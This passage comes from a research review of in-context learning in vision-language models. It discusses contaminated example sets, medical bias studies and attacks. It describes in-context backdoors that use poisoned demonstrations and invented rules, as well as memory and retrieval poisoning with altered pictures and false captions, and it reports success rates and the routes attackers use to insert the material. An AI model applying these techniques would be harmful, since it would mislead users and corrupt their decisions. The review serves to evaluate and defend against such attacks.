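Ordinary pictures had less room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The 32B model got 86.9% of them right without examples, so its accuracy could have risen by 13 points, but 16 examples didn't raise it. Five model families at roughly 30 billion parameters also improved on the full set of ordinary and edited pictures, by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

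The direction task needs more caution, because all its edited pictures show objects facing up or down and none of the ordinary ones do. A model could gain accuracy on the edited pictures simply by answering "up" or "down" more often. That would lower its accuracy on the ordinary pictures, but the 235B model gained 3 points on those and 39.8 points on the edited ones.

In a control test, the researchers replaced the 16 example pictures with blank ones of the same size and kept the questions and answers. The results show that the content of the example pictures mattered for the 32B model, measured on ordinary and edited pictures together.

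| Task | No examples | 16 examples | 16 examples with blank pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1% | 54.4% | 28.4% |
| Colour | 80.3% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| Sign shape | 86.4% | 94.5% | 81.5% |

Replacing the example pictures with blank ones removed the entire gain, unlike in the captioning experiment. The model probably needed the pictures to learn that answers should match what is visible, even when it is unusual. It couldn't learn that from an answer of "3" beside a blank square. Examples from another task also worked poorly. When the examples were 16 traffic signs and their shapes, accuracy at counting legs fell to 25.2%.

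Text didn't always outweigh the pictures either. Without examples, a misleading reminder such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered the 32B model's counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With the reminder and 16 examples, the model still reached 51.0%. But the reminder is a general statement and, unlike a concept's name, doesn't tell the model what to look for.

These experiments show that a large model can learn from pictures how to approach a task. They don't show that it would treat striped wings in five reference pictures as part of the meaning of "rufous crown". The 16 examples supported a sensible reading of the question, but to follow the wrong pictures in a reference set, a model would have to depart from the meaning of the name.

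### Masking the misleading part of a picture

Wang and colleagues also studied how the examples changed the model's reading of a new picture, using a method that matches image vectors to words with a similar meaning. In the picture of a three-legged peacock, some vectors match "peacock", which favours the habitual answer "2", and others match "leg", which favours the correct answer.

With 16 examples, the 32B model's attention to the average "peacock" vector fell by 0.0029, and its attention to the average "leg" vector rose by 0.0012. These changes are large relative to 0.0039, the attention each of the picture's 256 vectors would receive if it were spread evenly. Three other models shifted in the same direction. These shifts occurred in attention within the new picture, so examples can affect how a model processes a picture even if the model pays little attention to the examples when it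 answers.

The shift alone doesn't show that the "peacock" vectors caused the wrong answers, so the researchers went back to prompts without examples and blocked the model from attending to those vectors while it wrote its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen vectors that matched neither kind of word, because removing part of a picture could change the answer for reasons unrelated to peacocks.

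| Task, Qwen3-VL 32B | No mask | Random mask | Misleading vectors masked | 16 examples, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Sign shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |

Masking the misleading vectors raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points, while the random mask lowered it by 3.9. For Gemma-4 31B, the gain was 17.9 points and the loss was 4.4. These results are much better evidence about causes than the attention weights, because the researchers changed one part of the process and observed the effect on the answer.

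The masking test identifies a cause of errors in prompts without examples, but it doesn't prove that examples help by reducing attention to the same vectors. Masking and examples could improve the answer in different ways. A more direct test would restore the original attention to the "peacock" vectors in a prompt with 16 examples and check whether the errors return.

The researchers did mask the helpful vectors in prompts with 16 examples, and accuracy fell by 21 to 30 points on these three tasks. This result is less informative, because any model that counts legs will do badly when it can't attend to the legs, and the researchers don't report results with a random mask for comparison.

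Blocking attention has general limits too. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that blocking the answer's direct access to some text leaves indirect routes open, so the test measures only what the direct route adds. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that a drop in performance when a route is blocked doesn't show that the model uses that route in normal operation. The study therefore also used patching, which runs the model on two inputs and copies the internal representation of one part from the first run into the second.

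Patching would be a good way to test the effect of contamination. An experimenter could run an open model on a clean and a contaminated reference set, then copy the representations of the five wrong pictures into the clean run. If the model became more likely to report a rufous crown in a bird with striped wings, those pictures would be responsible. If nothing changed, repeating the test without the concept's name would help to show whether the model had stayed faithful to the concept or had ignored the pictures.

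### Whether better readers are easier to mislead

If ignoring examples protects models from bad ones, bad examples should do more harm to models that use examples better. An appendix of the Princeton study supports this. In its test, Qwen3-VL received 32 examples with shuffled answers, using pictures of simple shapes for which the model has no misleading habits.

| Model | No examples | 32 examples with shuffled answers |
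|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 81.1% | 57.5% |

The small model scores as almost perfectly robust on this test, probably because it makes little use of examples of any kind. It also gains little from correct examples on the edited pictures. The large model, which gains the most from correct examples, lost 23.6 points. The drop grew with model size across the family.

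The questions in this test state the task plainly, such as "How many circles are there?", and the 235B model could usually answer them without help, but its examples still led it away from the correct answers. So a clear instruction doesn't fully protect a capable model when most of its examples are wrong. Most of these tasks have six possible answers, so shuffling would leave about one example in six correct by chance. This contamination is far higher than the 20% in the bird test, and the wrong answers didn't consistently favour one alternative.

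Training gives similar evidence. The model that Shabtay and colleagues trained on hidden rules did worse than the untrained one when the examples followed a foreign rule, but not when their answers were shuffled. So reading the examples better did more harm when the wrong examples agreed with each other, as they do in a reference set where every wrong picture shows the same B.

Models that are better at reading example images aren't always easier to mislead. GPT-4o can learn from pictures, but it kept giving true answers when Xu and colleagues reversed every answer in its examples. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain some of this. In the captioning study, Idefics2 followed detailed instructions better after instruction tuning but gained less from examples. Its caption score with examples, which measures agreement with human captions, was about 20 points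 lower. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that developers can change how much a model relies on examples without changing its visual ability.

None of these experiments distinguishes how well a model uses example images from how well it notices when one doesn't fit the concept's name, because none tests a range of models on a named concept with a minority of images that contradict it. Running the bird test on the Qwen3-VL family would separate the two abilities. If the larger models made more errors on poisoned negatives, their better use of the examples would be outweighing their better judgement about the name. If they gained more from clean references without making more of those errors, they would be both better at using examples and more faithful to the stated concept.

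## Attacks that plant a false association through the examples

Unlike accidental contamination, an attack can use wrong examples chosen for their effect. In one attack on four leading models of 2024, one or two altered demonstrations were enough to link an ordinary visual condition, such as darkness, to a wrong answer. The models then gave that answer for more than 80% of new pictures with the same condition, but still classified most other pictures correctly. This resembles the spurious association that De Santis and colleagues tested for in the bird test, where they found no significant effect. However, the altered demonstrations also stated the association in words, so the models didn't have to work it out from the pictures.

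### Darkness as a trigger

Attacks on prompt examples began with text. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ICLPoison, which makes small changes to the wording of the examples but keeps their labels correct. It lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10%.

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucinated Concepts Cross Modals*, extended such attacks to pictures. They call their attack a backdoor, a hidden rule that leaves a model's behaviour normal until some trigger appears. Earlier backdoors in vision-language models relied on access to the training data, but here the attacker can edit only the prompt, for instance through a malicious browser extension or a shared prompt template.

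A poisoned demonstration might show a stop sign at night with the answer "60 km/h speed limit" and an invented law under which every traffic sign against a dark background counts as a 60 km/h limit. The other demonstrations are correct. The attack success rate is the share of targeted test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Here, those inputs are new pictures that contain the trigger, such as a dark background.

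The table shows image classification results. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the accuracy on clean inputs (pictures without the trigger).

| Model | 1 of 3 poisoned | 1 of 5 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 98.6% / 92.3% | 96.0% / 93.5% | 93.9% / 95.2% | 92.1% / 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% / 83.1% | 97.3% / 85.3% | 93.2% / 91.5% | 91.0% / 92.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2% / 82.0% | 86.5% / 85.3% | 83.9% / 87.4% | 81.3% / 93.5% |
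| Grok-2V | 94.0% / 81.6% | 92.5% / 82.1% | 85.0% / 83.8% | 82.1% / 85.6% |

These effects are specific to the trigger. With 2 of 17 demonstrations poisoned, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 91.0% of the pictures with the trigger and made mistakes on 7.3% of the others. Even if all those mistakes were the attacker's answer, the gap between the two groups would be almost 84 points. With clean demonstrations the gap should be close to zero, because a model is unlikely to associate dark pictures with one arbitrary label. The difference-in-differences $\Delta$ is therefore probably above 80 points, compared with a gap of 3.4 in the bird test.

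The attack also worked with other weather and light conditions. On real photographs, its success rate against GPT-4o was 89.6% for darkness, 92.8% for rain and 93.5% for fog. On generated pictures, the rates were 89.0%, 90.7% and 83.2%. The models evidently recognised the condition in new scenes and weren't just matching one picture.

The effect of the contamination rate is harder to determine. The share of poisoned demonstrations fell from 33% to 12% across the table, and the attack success rate fell by only 6.5 to 11.9 points. But the number of demonstrations also changed, from one poisoned and two correct in the shortest prompts to two poisoned and 15 correct in the longest. Only two comparisons hold the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed: 1 of 3 with 1 of 5, and 2 of 15 with 2 of 17. In both, adding two correct demonstrations lowered the attack success rate by at most 2.9 points.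 Keeping 17 demonstrations throughout and varying how many are poisoned would give a clearer answer.

In image captioning, the attack worked better with longer prompts on the two models that had resisted it most. Its success rate on Gemini rose from 77.3% with 1 of 3 demonstrations poisoned to 83.5% with 2 of 17, and its rate on Grok-2V rose from 72.4% to 82.0%. The second poisoned demonstration may have mattered more here than the extra correct ones.

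Hou and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves normal performance, but their main results don't include accuracy with only correct demonstrations. GPT-4o scored 83.1% with 1 of 3 demonstrations poisoned, possibly because the poisoned demonstration lowered performance generally, or because two correct demonstrations help less than 15.

### Stating an association and showing it

To learn the association in the bird test, GPT-4.1 would have had to identify what the five wrong pictures had in common and infer that the name applied to it. The demonstrations in the backdoor attack state the feature, the answer and the connection between them, so the model only has to recognise a dark background and apply that rule.

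This is the most important difference between the two experiments. A model that follows a false rule in its prompt has a security problem, but it hasn't necessarily learned anything from the example pictures. It might behave the same way if the prompt contained the rule but no poisoned picture.

The earlier calculation for an invented reference set gives a rough idea of how much merely naming the feature helps an attack. With two wrong pictures in 25, the odds against any particular B are still about 1,000 to 1, because the reader spreads a 1% chance of an extra attribute over 311 candidates. If a sentence singles out B, the whole 1% applies to B and the odds against it fall to about 3 to 1, even if the reader gives the sentence no credit for being true.

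The models' answers suggest that they used the wording. Hou and colleagues measured how often an answer repeated the false reason, which they call leakage. GPT-4o repeated it in 86.6% of answers and the other three models in 91.0% to 97.5%. In a stealthier version of the attack, the demonstrations still contained the reason but marked it as something to leave out of the answer. Leakage fell to between 40.3% and 63.3%, while the attack success rate fell by less than 4 points on every model.

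The stealthier version changes whether the reason appears in the answer, but the model is given the reason in both versions. The experiments lack a control in which the poisoned demonstration has the same picture and wrong answer but no reason. A prompt with the reason but no poisoned picture would also be useful. If the attack worked almost as well without the reason, the models would be inferring the association from pictures and answers. If only the prompt without the poisoned picture worked that well, the pictures would be nearly irrelevant.

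A wrong answer without a reason would probably not have the same effect with only 1 of 3 demonstrations poisoned. A single night-time stop sign with the answer "60 km/h speed limit" could be a labelling error or a sign of some odd rule about stop signs. One picture isn't enough to identify darkness as the cause. The experiments with shuffled answers and foreign rules showed that wrong answers without a reason can mislead models, but most or all of the examples in those experiments were wrong.

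The large effect here and the small one in the bird test could both arise because models generally give more weight to text than to example pictures. GPT-4.1 would then follow the name "rufous crown" and ignore the striped wings, and GPT-4o would follow the invented law and ignore what a stop sign normally means. Whether text protects or misleads a model would depend on whether the text is correct.

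Hou and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are easier to attack, because o1 and GPT-4o usually had the highest attack success rates. But the comparison covers only four models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't establish this. All four date from 2024, and newer models might be less likely to accept an invented law, or they might apply it more reliably.

### False pictures in an agent's memory

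Some AI agents keep a long-term memory of earlier conversations, including pictures the user shared. For each new question, the system retrieves the most relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker tampers with these pictures.

The experiments used simulated conversations spanning several months, with 346 questions about what the user had said or shown. In one example, a user shares photographs of a dog and the assistant identifies it as a Cocker Spaniel. The attack leaves this exchange unchanged but alters the stored picture and its caption to indicate a Brittany Spaniel.

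The experiment had three conditions. The clean condition used the original memory. The "oracle" condition replaced the original picture with a real picture of another concept and paired it with a false caption. The "adversarial" condition kept the original picture but changed its pixels slightly, so that a model would process it as the other concept but a person wouldn't notice the change. Its caption described the other concept.

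With GPT-4o and five different memory systems, the average attack success rate was 67.9% in the oracle condition and 61.6% in the adversarial one. Bouzidi and colleagues explain that oracle success equals the retrieval rate by construction, so it measures how often the system retrieved the false entry, not how often GPT-4o was misled by it. The share of correct answers is a better guide to the harm. Averaged over the five systems, it fell from 71% in the clean condition to 53% in the oracle condition and 55% in the adversarial one. Many questions could still be answered from the text of the conversation.

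Another version of the attack added a false picture on a topic that the user had never discussed. For example, the agent might later have to say whether a meal in the picture was safe for someone with an allergy. The adversarial rate, here the share of answers that contained the false claim, ranged from 37.5% to 81.3% across the memory systems. All the published rates for GPT-4o are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each system was tested on only 16 questions. In two of the four categories the false answer was "yes", and there is no rate for the same questions without an attack, so some of these successes may reflect a tendency to say yes.

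In the main description, the attack changes only images, but according to the appendix, it also changes the captions. The false caption in each poisoned entry names the wrong answer at the beginning and the end. Bouzidi and colleagues report no results for changing the image alone or the caption alone, so the separate effects of image and caption remain unknown.

Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that the picture may matter. With one memory system, the attack success rate was 80.0% in the oracle condition but only 6.0% in the adversarial condition, although the system retrieved the false entry about equally often in both. The pixel changes apparently didn't make Claude recognize the other concept in the image. But the captions also differed between the two conditions, and the oracle figure is again just the retrieval rate. Claude's share of correct answers still fell from 55% to 48%, so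 it could avoid the attacker's answer without recovering the right one.

A defence experiment has the same problem. Blurring the pictures reduced the average success of the second attack on GPT-4o mini from 35.9% to 15.6%, but the defence also generated new captions from the blurred pictures, so picture and text again changed together.

A successful false memory makes the agent give a wrong answer about one stored picture, which isn't a spurious association in the sense of the bird test. Bouzidi and colleagues didn't test whether a false memory of one dog changes how the agent identifies other dogs.

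### Changing only the picture or only the text

Other studies from 2026 do separate the two, though with different models and questions. They test attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database for relevant items and adds them to the prompt.

In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) paired unaltered pictures with false captions. Their attack success rate reached 91% on one set of questions, but they counted any answer that appeared in the false caption, so a correct answer could count as a success. The two models they tested, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, are also old. Still, the false captions often misled these models.

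In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the picture. An attacker could, for example, alter the number of toes in a photograph of a rooster and wait for someone to ask how many toes roosters have. The model received the question and the retrieved picture, with no caption. Across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in 40% to 65% of cases when the system had to find the edited picture among 30,000 others.

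They also checked which questions each model could answer without a picture. On those questions, the edited picture still led to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average, so a picture can override what a recent model knows even without supporting text. When the model received the edited picture directly, colour changes succeeded in 86.9% of cases but layout changes in only 53.9%, perhaps because layout is harder to read.

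This weakens the idea that models rely on text over pictures. But in this attack the model only has to read a fact from a picture that the system has supplied as evidence, and one edited photograph can convey a falsehood almost as directly as a sentence can. The model doesn't have to compare several pictures and determine whether a feature they share belongs to a concept.

Adding two more retrieved pictures lowered the success rate from 70.6% to 63.1% in a sample of 180 cases. This is weak evidence that two good pictures can't offset a bad one, because the extra pictures came from general photo collections and may have had nothing to do with the question, unlike the 20 correct birds in a contaminated reference set.

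### Getting the wrong pictures into the prompt

An attacker who can't edit the prompt has to make the system retrieve the poisoned item. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was the first attack of this kind on vision-language models. It could control the answer to a chosen question with a single database entry, and an extension targeted whole classes of questions. The entry's image gets it retrieved, and its text misleads the model. Liang and colleagues found that a text filter blocked all of a sample of these entries, because the text contained instructions on what to answer, as in the backdoor attack.

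A single poisoned entry is a tiny share of a large database, but if it is one of three items the system retrieves, it makes up a third of the retrieved material in the prompt. The success of *PoisonedEye* therefore doesn't imply that one wrong picture among 25 references would have much effect.

Retrieval attacks can also work without any false content. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, took pictures unrelated to a question and altered them slightly so that the search ranked them highly. The database captioned these pictures automatically, and the attack was designed to keep the captions correct. The attacker added three pictures per question and the system retrieved three items, so the added pictures could displace all the useful evidence. Attacks on individual questions succeeded 77.6% of the time on average, where success meant turning a correct answer into a wrong one.

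In one case, a model that had correctly named a grape species, *Vitis labrusca*, answered "Unknown" after the attack. The model had lost the information it needed rather than learned a false association. A high attack success rate can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the attacker has to produce a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

### What an attacker of a reference set could control

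The table compares these attacks with silent contamination, in which a reference set contains some wrong pictures and no text points them out.

| Case | Pictures | Answers or captions | Reason or instruction in words | Selection for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Show the trigger | Wrong answers | Yes | Attacker edits the prompt |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Replaced or altered | False captions | No general rule, but the caption can name the wrong answer | Depends on retrieval from memory |
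| Zhang and colleagues | Attract the search | Malicious text | Yes | Attacker influences retrieval |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Unchanged | False captions | No general rule, but the caption supports the wrong answer | Attacker influences retrieval |
| Liang and colleagues | Edited to show a false fact | None | No | Edited picture stays similar to a relevant one |
| Ju and colleagues | Altered to rank highly | Correct automatic captions | No | Attacker influences retrieval |
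| Silent contamination | Some show B without A | Only the shared concept name | No | A person or program picks the set |

Silent contamination gives the model the least help in learning the false association. The only text is the concept's name, so the model would have to infer from several pictures that striped wings count as a rufous crown, even though the name means something else. None of the attacks requires that kind of inference, so their high success rates are weak evidence about how often models make it.

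An attacker who could change only the reference pictures would have options the bird test didn't explore, such as choosing a B that closely resembles A or filling more of the set. If a program chooses references by similarity, techniques like those of Ju and colleagues might help get the attacker's pictures selected.

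## Medical images with noisy or skewed examples

Examples can mislead a model even if nobody has tampered with them. A hospital that builds a prompt from its own records might include an irrelevant case, or take most of its malignant lesions from patients with dark skin. Those lesions would be labelled correctly, but the examples would still link skin colour to cancer. Two studies from 2025 tested situations like these. Adding an irrelevant case lowered accuracy slightly, but we can't tell from the test why. Linking a group of patients to a diagnosis changed the models' answers for that group specifically, which is close to a spurious association.

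### One irrelevant case

Nine doctors and two medical students wrote the 111 problems in *SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which cover medical images from MRI scans to photographs of the retina. Each problem has a question about one image and at least two worked examples, 3.65 on average, that show how to answer it.

The researchers then made two noisy versions by adding one example to each problem. The random-noise version takes it from anywhere in the collection, and the targeted-noise version takes it from the same medical specialty. The extra example typically makes up about a fifth of the set, similar to the share of wrong pictures in the bird test. But it is irrelevant rather than wrong, because its answer is correct for its own question.

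| Model | Original examples | Random noise | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 21.6% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 18.7% | 18.0% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 24.3% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 23.7% | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 10.2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.6% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 20.9% | 18.9% | 16.1% |
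| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41.8% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| Average | 24.9% | 22.7% | 22.6% |

Average accuracy fell by a relative 9.1% with random noise and 9.5% with targeted noise, or 2.3 and 2.4 percentage points, which is two to three problems out of 111. The abstract presents 9.5% as the most that one bad example can reduce accuracy, but individual models varied much more. LLaVA-Med lost over 80% of its accuracy with targeted noise, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved with both kinds. Without LLaVA-Med, the average declines would be 7.1% with random noise and 6.1% with targeted noise, so targeted noise was slightly more harmful on average only because of that model.

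Most of the changes are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which have standard deviations of up to 4.7 points. And most of these models weren't learning much from the original examples. Six of the nine scored below 27.9%, which is what picking one of the example answers at random would score. The three that did better, all from the Qwen family, averaged 35.0% with the original examples, 34.4% with random noise and 33.8% with targeted noise. GPT-4o had the best score on the original problems, 49.9%, but it wasn't in the noise test, which covered only open models.

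Even a large fall in accuracy wouldn't show that a model had learned a feature from the extra example. Suppose a problem asks what kind of bleeding a brain scan shows, and the extra example is a photograph of a rash. The model might fail because the task is less clear, because the rash example has a different answer format, or because the prompt is longer. SMMILE can't separate these causes from a spurious association, because it has one test image per problem and its scores don't include the wrong answers themselves.

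The order of the examples affected accuracy much more than the noise did. Rieff and colleagues varied the position of the example that has the same answer as the test question, using the 69 problems with at least one such example. Putting it last raised accuracy by up to 71 points, and putting it first lowered accuracy by up to 47.

They call this a recency bias and recommend placing the most relevant example last. But they define relevance by the answer, so a model that copies the last example's answer would show the same pattern. It would be right whenever the matching example came last and usually wrong when it came first, because the last example would then have a different answer. The effect of an irrelevant example may therefore depend on its position, which the paper doesn't specify for the noise test.

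Wrong labels may do more harm than irrelevant cases. In *MedICL*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) retrieved examples for an old 7-billion-parameter medical model from a bank of radiology questions. When 10% of the bank's labels were wrong, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 33.75% to 28.10%, slightly below the 29.67% that the best comparable model scored without examples. With six examples per prompt, about half of the prompts would contain at least one wrong label if the errors were random.

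Their own method lost only 1.2 points, from 43.60% to 42.40%. It keeps an example mainly if the model can reproduce its answer after seeing the other examples, which should remove isolated errors. It might work less well on a contaminated reference set, because several wrong pictures with the same feature could lead the model to reproduce one another's answers, and the method would then keep them.

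### Linking a group of patients to a diagnosis

In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on diagnosing malignancy in skin lesions and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays.

| | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images available as examples | 311 | 400 |
| Test images | 104 | 100 |
| Groups, in equal numbers | Light skin, dark skin | Men, women |
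| Share with the disease, in each group | About 25% | 50% |

The first experiment kept the number of examples constant and changed how many were positive. The models' rate of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. The two exceptions were X-ray prompts in which every example was positive. A reference set also contains only positive examples. Claude refused to answer on X-rays so often that Xu and colleagues left it out of the X-ray part.

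The second experiment changed how common the disease was in each group. For instance, a prompt could show more malignant lesions on dark skin than on light skin. The researchers then measured the gap between the groups in the models' answers:

$$G = P(\text{“malignant”} \mid \text{dark skin}) - P(\text{“malignant”} \mid \text{light skin})$$

In most combinations of model and task, this gap grew with the gap in the examples. It reached about 30 percentage points on skin lesions and about 10 on X-rays.

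Copying the most common label would affect both groups alike, so $G$ would stay roughly the same unless the groups started from very different rates. The second experiment therefore separates a link between group and diagnosis from the general copying in the first. It can't rule out that a model copies the labels of the examples that look most like the new picture, and skin colour would strongly affect which examples those are.

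Local copying would count as a spurious association if it produced false positives, because the definition doesn't depend on the mechanism. Xu and colleagues report average answers over benign and malignant lesions together, not false positive rates. But malignant lesions make up only about a quarter of each group, so a gap of 30 points must come at least partly from the models calling benign lesions malignant more often in one group than in the other.

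This study still differs from the bird test because all its example labels are correct, so nothing in the prompt conflicts with the meaning of "malignant". It is closer to the pictures of hummingbirds with feeders than to the striped wings presented as examples of a rufous crown. It therefore can't show whether a model would reject an example that contradicts the name.

Using the link between skin tone and malignancy can also be reasonable. If a disease is more common in one group of patients, a good doctor takes that into account, and a model might treat the examples as a sample of the clinic's patients. It can do this without treating dark skin as part of what makes a lesion malignant. Its answers were worse here because the disease was equally common in both groups of test images. A hospital would create the same problem if it picked examples for their teaching value or because they were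 easy to find.

### What the reviewers disputed

The study appeared at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing that publishes its reviews. One reviewer objected that the skin test had only about 12 malignant images per group and that three runs per condition were too few. Xu and colleagues replied that most of their experiments measure how the answers change with the prompt, and that this change should depend little on the particular test images.

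This reply is partly convincing. The same images appear under every prompt, so an unusually difficult image won't create a trend by itself. But a 10-point gap on X-rays is five of the 50 images in a group, and a different set of 100 X-rays could easily give a different figure. The researchers also said that most of their comparisons were statistically significant with three runs, but some were not, including one of the X-ray results on group and diagnosis.

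The same reviewer asked whether the prompt's wording had affected the results, since Claude's instructions explicitly asked for demographic fairness. That might explain its many refusals. The researchers had informally tried other wordings and seen the same trends, but had not tested this systematically.

Another reviewer doubted that the X-ray task was useful, because the models were poor at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray. The models identified skin type very accurately, and Xu and colleagues think this difference explains why the effect was larger on skin. A model can't associate a diagnosis with a feature it doesn't detect, so one would expect a weak result on X-rays, which makes the task somewhat useful as a comparison.

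But the two tasks differ in too many ways to establish the explanation, and GPT-4o doesn't fit it well. It identified sex better than the other models, yet its pneumothorax answers varied less with the examples than theirs did. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages it from using sex in a diagnosis. The reviewer changed their recommendation from accept to reject because of the study's narrow scope, but the other two reviewers recommended acceptance and the conference published the paper.

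### Balanced examples and ink marks

Balancing the examples didn't always make the models treat the groups equally. A third experiment increased the number of examples while keeping the disease equally common in both groups and as common in the examples as in the test images. GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often on light and dark skin when it had no examples, but about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin when it had them. Gemini began with a gap of about 20 points, which shrank a little. On X-rays, neither model developed a clear gap between men and women.

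GPT-4o also became more accurate on dark skin and less accurate on light skin, whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of malignant lesions the model finds with the share of its "malignant" answers that are right. The score depends heavily on the dozen or so malignant images in each group, so the reviewer's complaint about sample size matters most for this result.

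These examples contained no link between group and diagnosis, so a difference between groups isn't enough to show that a model learned such a link. The second experiment accounts for this by changing the link while keeping the number of examples the same.

Some of the same researchers looked for the visual features involved (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*). They needed access to a model's internal calculations, so they used OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an old open model that showed a similar change in accuracy. They estimated how much thousands of concepts affected its "malignant" answers. Two influential concepts, "tattoo" and "purpura", corresponded to the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The ink suggests that a doctor was suspicious, but it isn't a sign of cancer.

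They checked this by adding four purple dots to generated images of skin with no lesion. Without example images, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" on both light and dark skin. With 16 examples, four of them malignant, the dots still had this effect on dark skin but not on light skin.

This is better evidence about a specific feature than the accuracy gap is, because only the dots changed and none of the test images showed cancer. It also shows that the examples weakened a shortcut the model already had, at least for light skin. If ink often appears with malignant lesions in this collection, losing the shortcut might explain why accuracy fell there.

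Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may be more common in the example pictures of one skin type than the other, but they didn't vary the ink in the examples. Researchers could test whether the model learns to associate ink with a diagnosis from its prompt by adding ink to malignant examples in one prompt and to benign examples in another, then repeating the test with the dots.

### Other studies of group balance

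Using eye images from a glaucoma collection, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* that accuracy differed more between groups when the examples were more unbalanced, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation is based on nine data points, one for each combination of three ways of choosing examples and three attributes (gender, race and ethnicity).

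They concluded that the imbalance causes the differences, but the attributes already differed when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy gap was 5.1 points for gender, 11.3 for race and 13.2 for ethnicity. Gender was also the most balanced attribute in the examples, so the correlation could arise even if balance had no effect.

The paper's method of choosing balanced examples gave an average gap of 5.75 points, compared with 6.08 for random examples. That difference is too small to rely on, especially since the paper's tables are inconsistent. The gender and race figures that the main table lists for choosing similar images appear in another table as the balanced method's results.

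A newer study outside medicine shows how easily copying from examples can look like a change in bias. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, examples showing only men or only women. The models then tended to get the other sex's gender wrong more often, both in captions and when choosing between "his" and "her". In one pronoun test without examples, MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples of women, it was 27.2 points higher for men than for women.

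The examples of women also contained the word "her", so a model could produce this result by repeating that word. The effect disappeared when the models answered questions whose answers didn't involve gender. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem because the answers in their study were diagnoses and never named the group.

### Clinical collections and laboratory tests

Studies with real medical images can show which features are likely to contaminate an example set. The bird test paired attributes at random, but in medicine the most worrying pairs come from how doctors work. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes how doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A reference set of 25 X-rays with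 a pneumothorax could easily include ten with drains, and all ten would be correct examples.

Clinical studies also reveal practical problems that a test on bird images would miss, such as a model refusing to answer, or becoming more accurate for some patients and less accurate for others.

A patient's X-ray may show a drain, wires and the marks of a particular hospital together, and the patient's sex also affects the image. Xu and colleagues balanced their X-rays by sex and diagnosis but not by drains. If a model's answers change with such examples, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. In a laboratory test, the experimenter can change one feature at a time and can include examples that contradict their labels, which a hospital would try to avoid. To test the effect of drains, the experimenter would show the model example X-rays of the same patients with and without the drain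 edited out, then test it on X-rays of healthy lungs with a drain.
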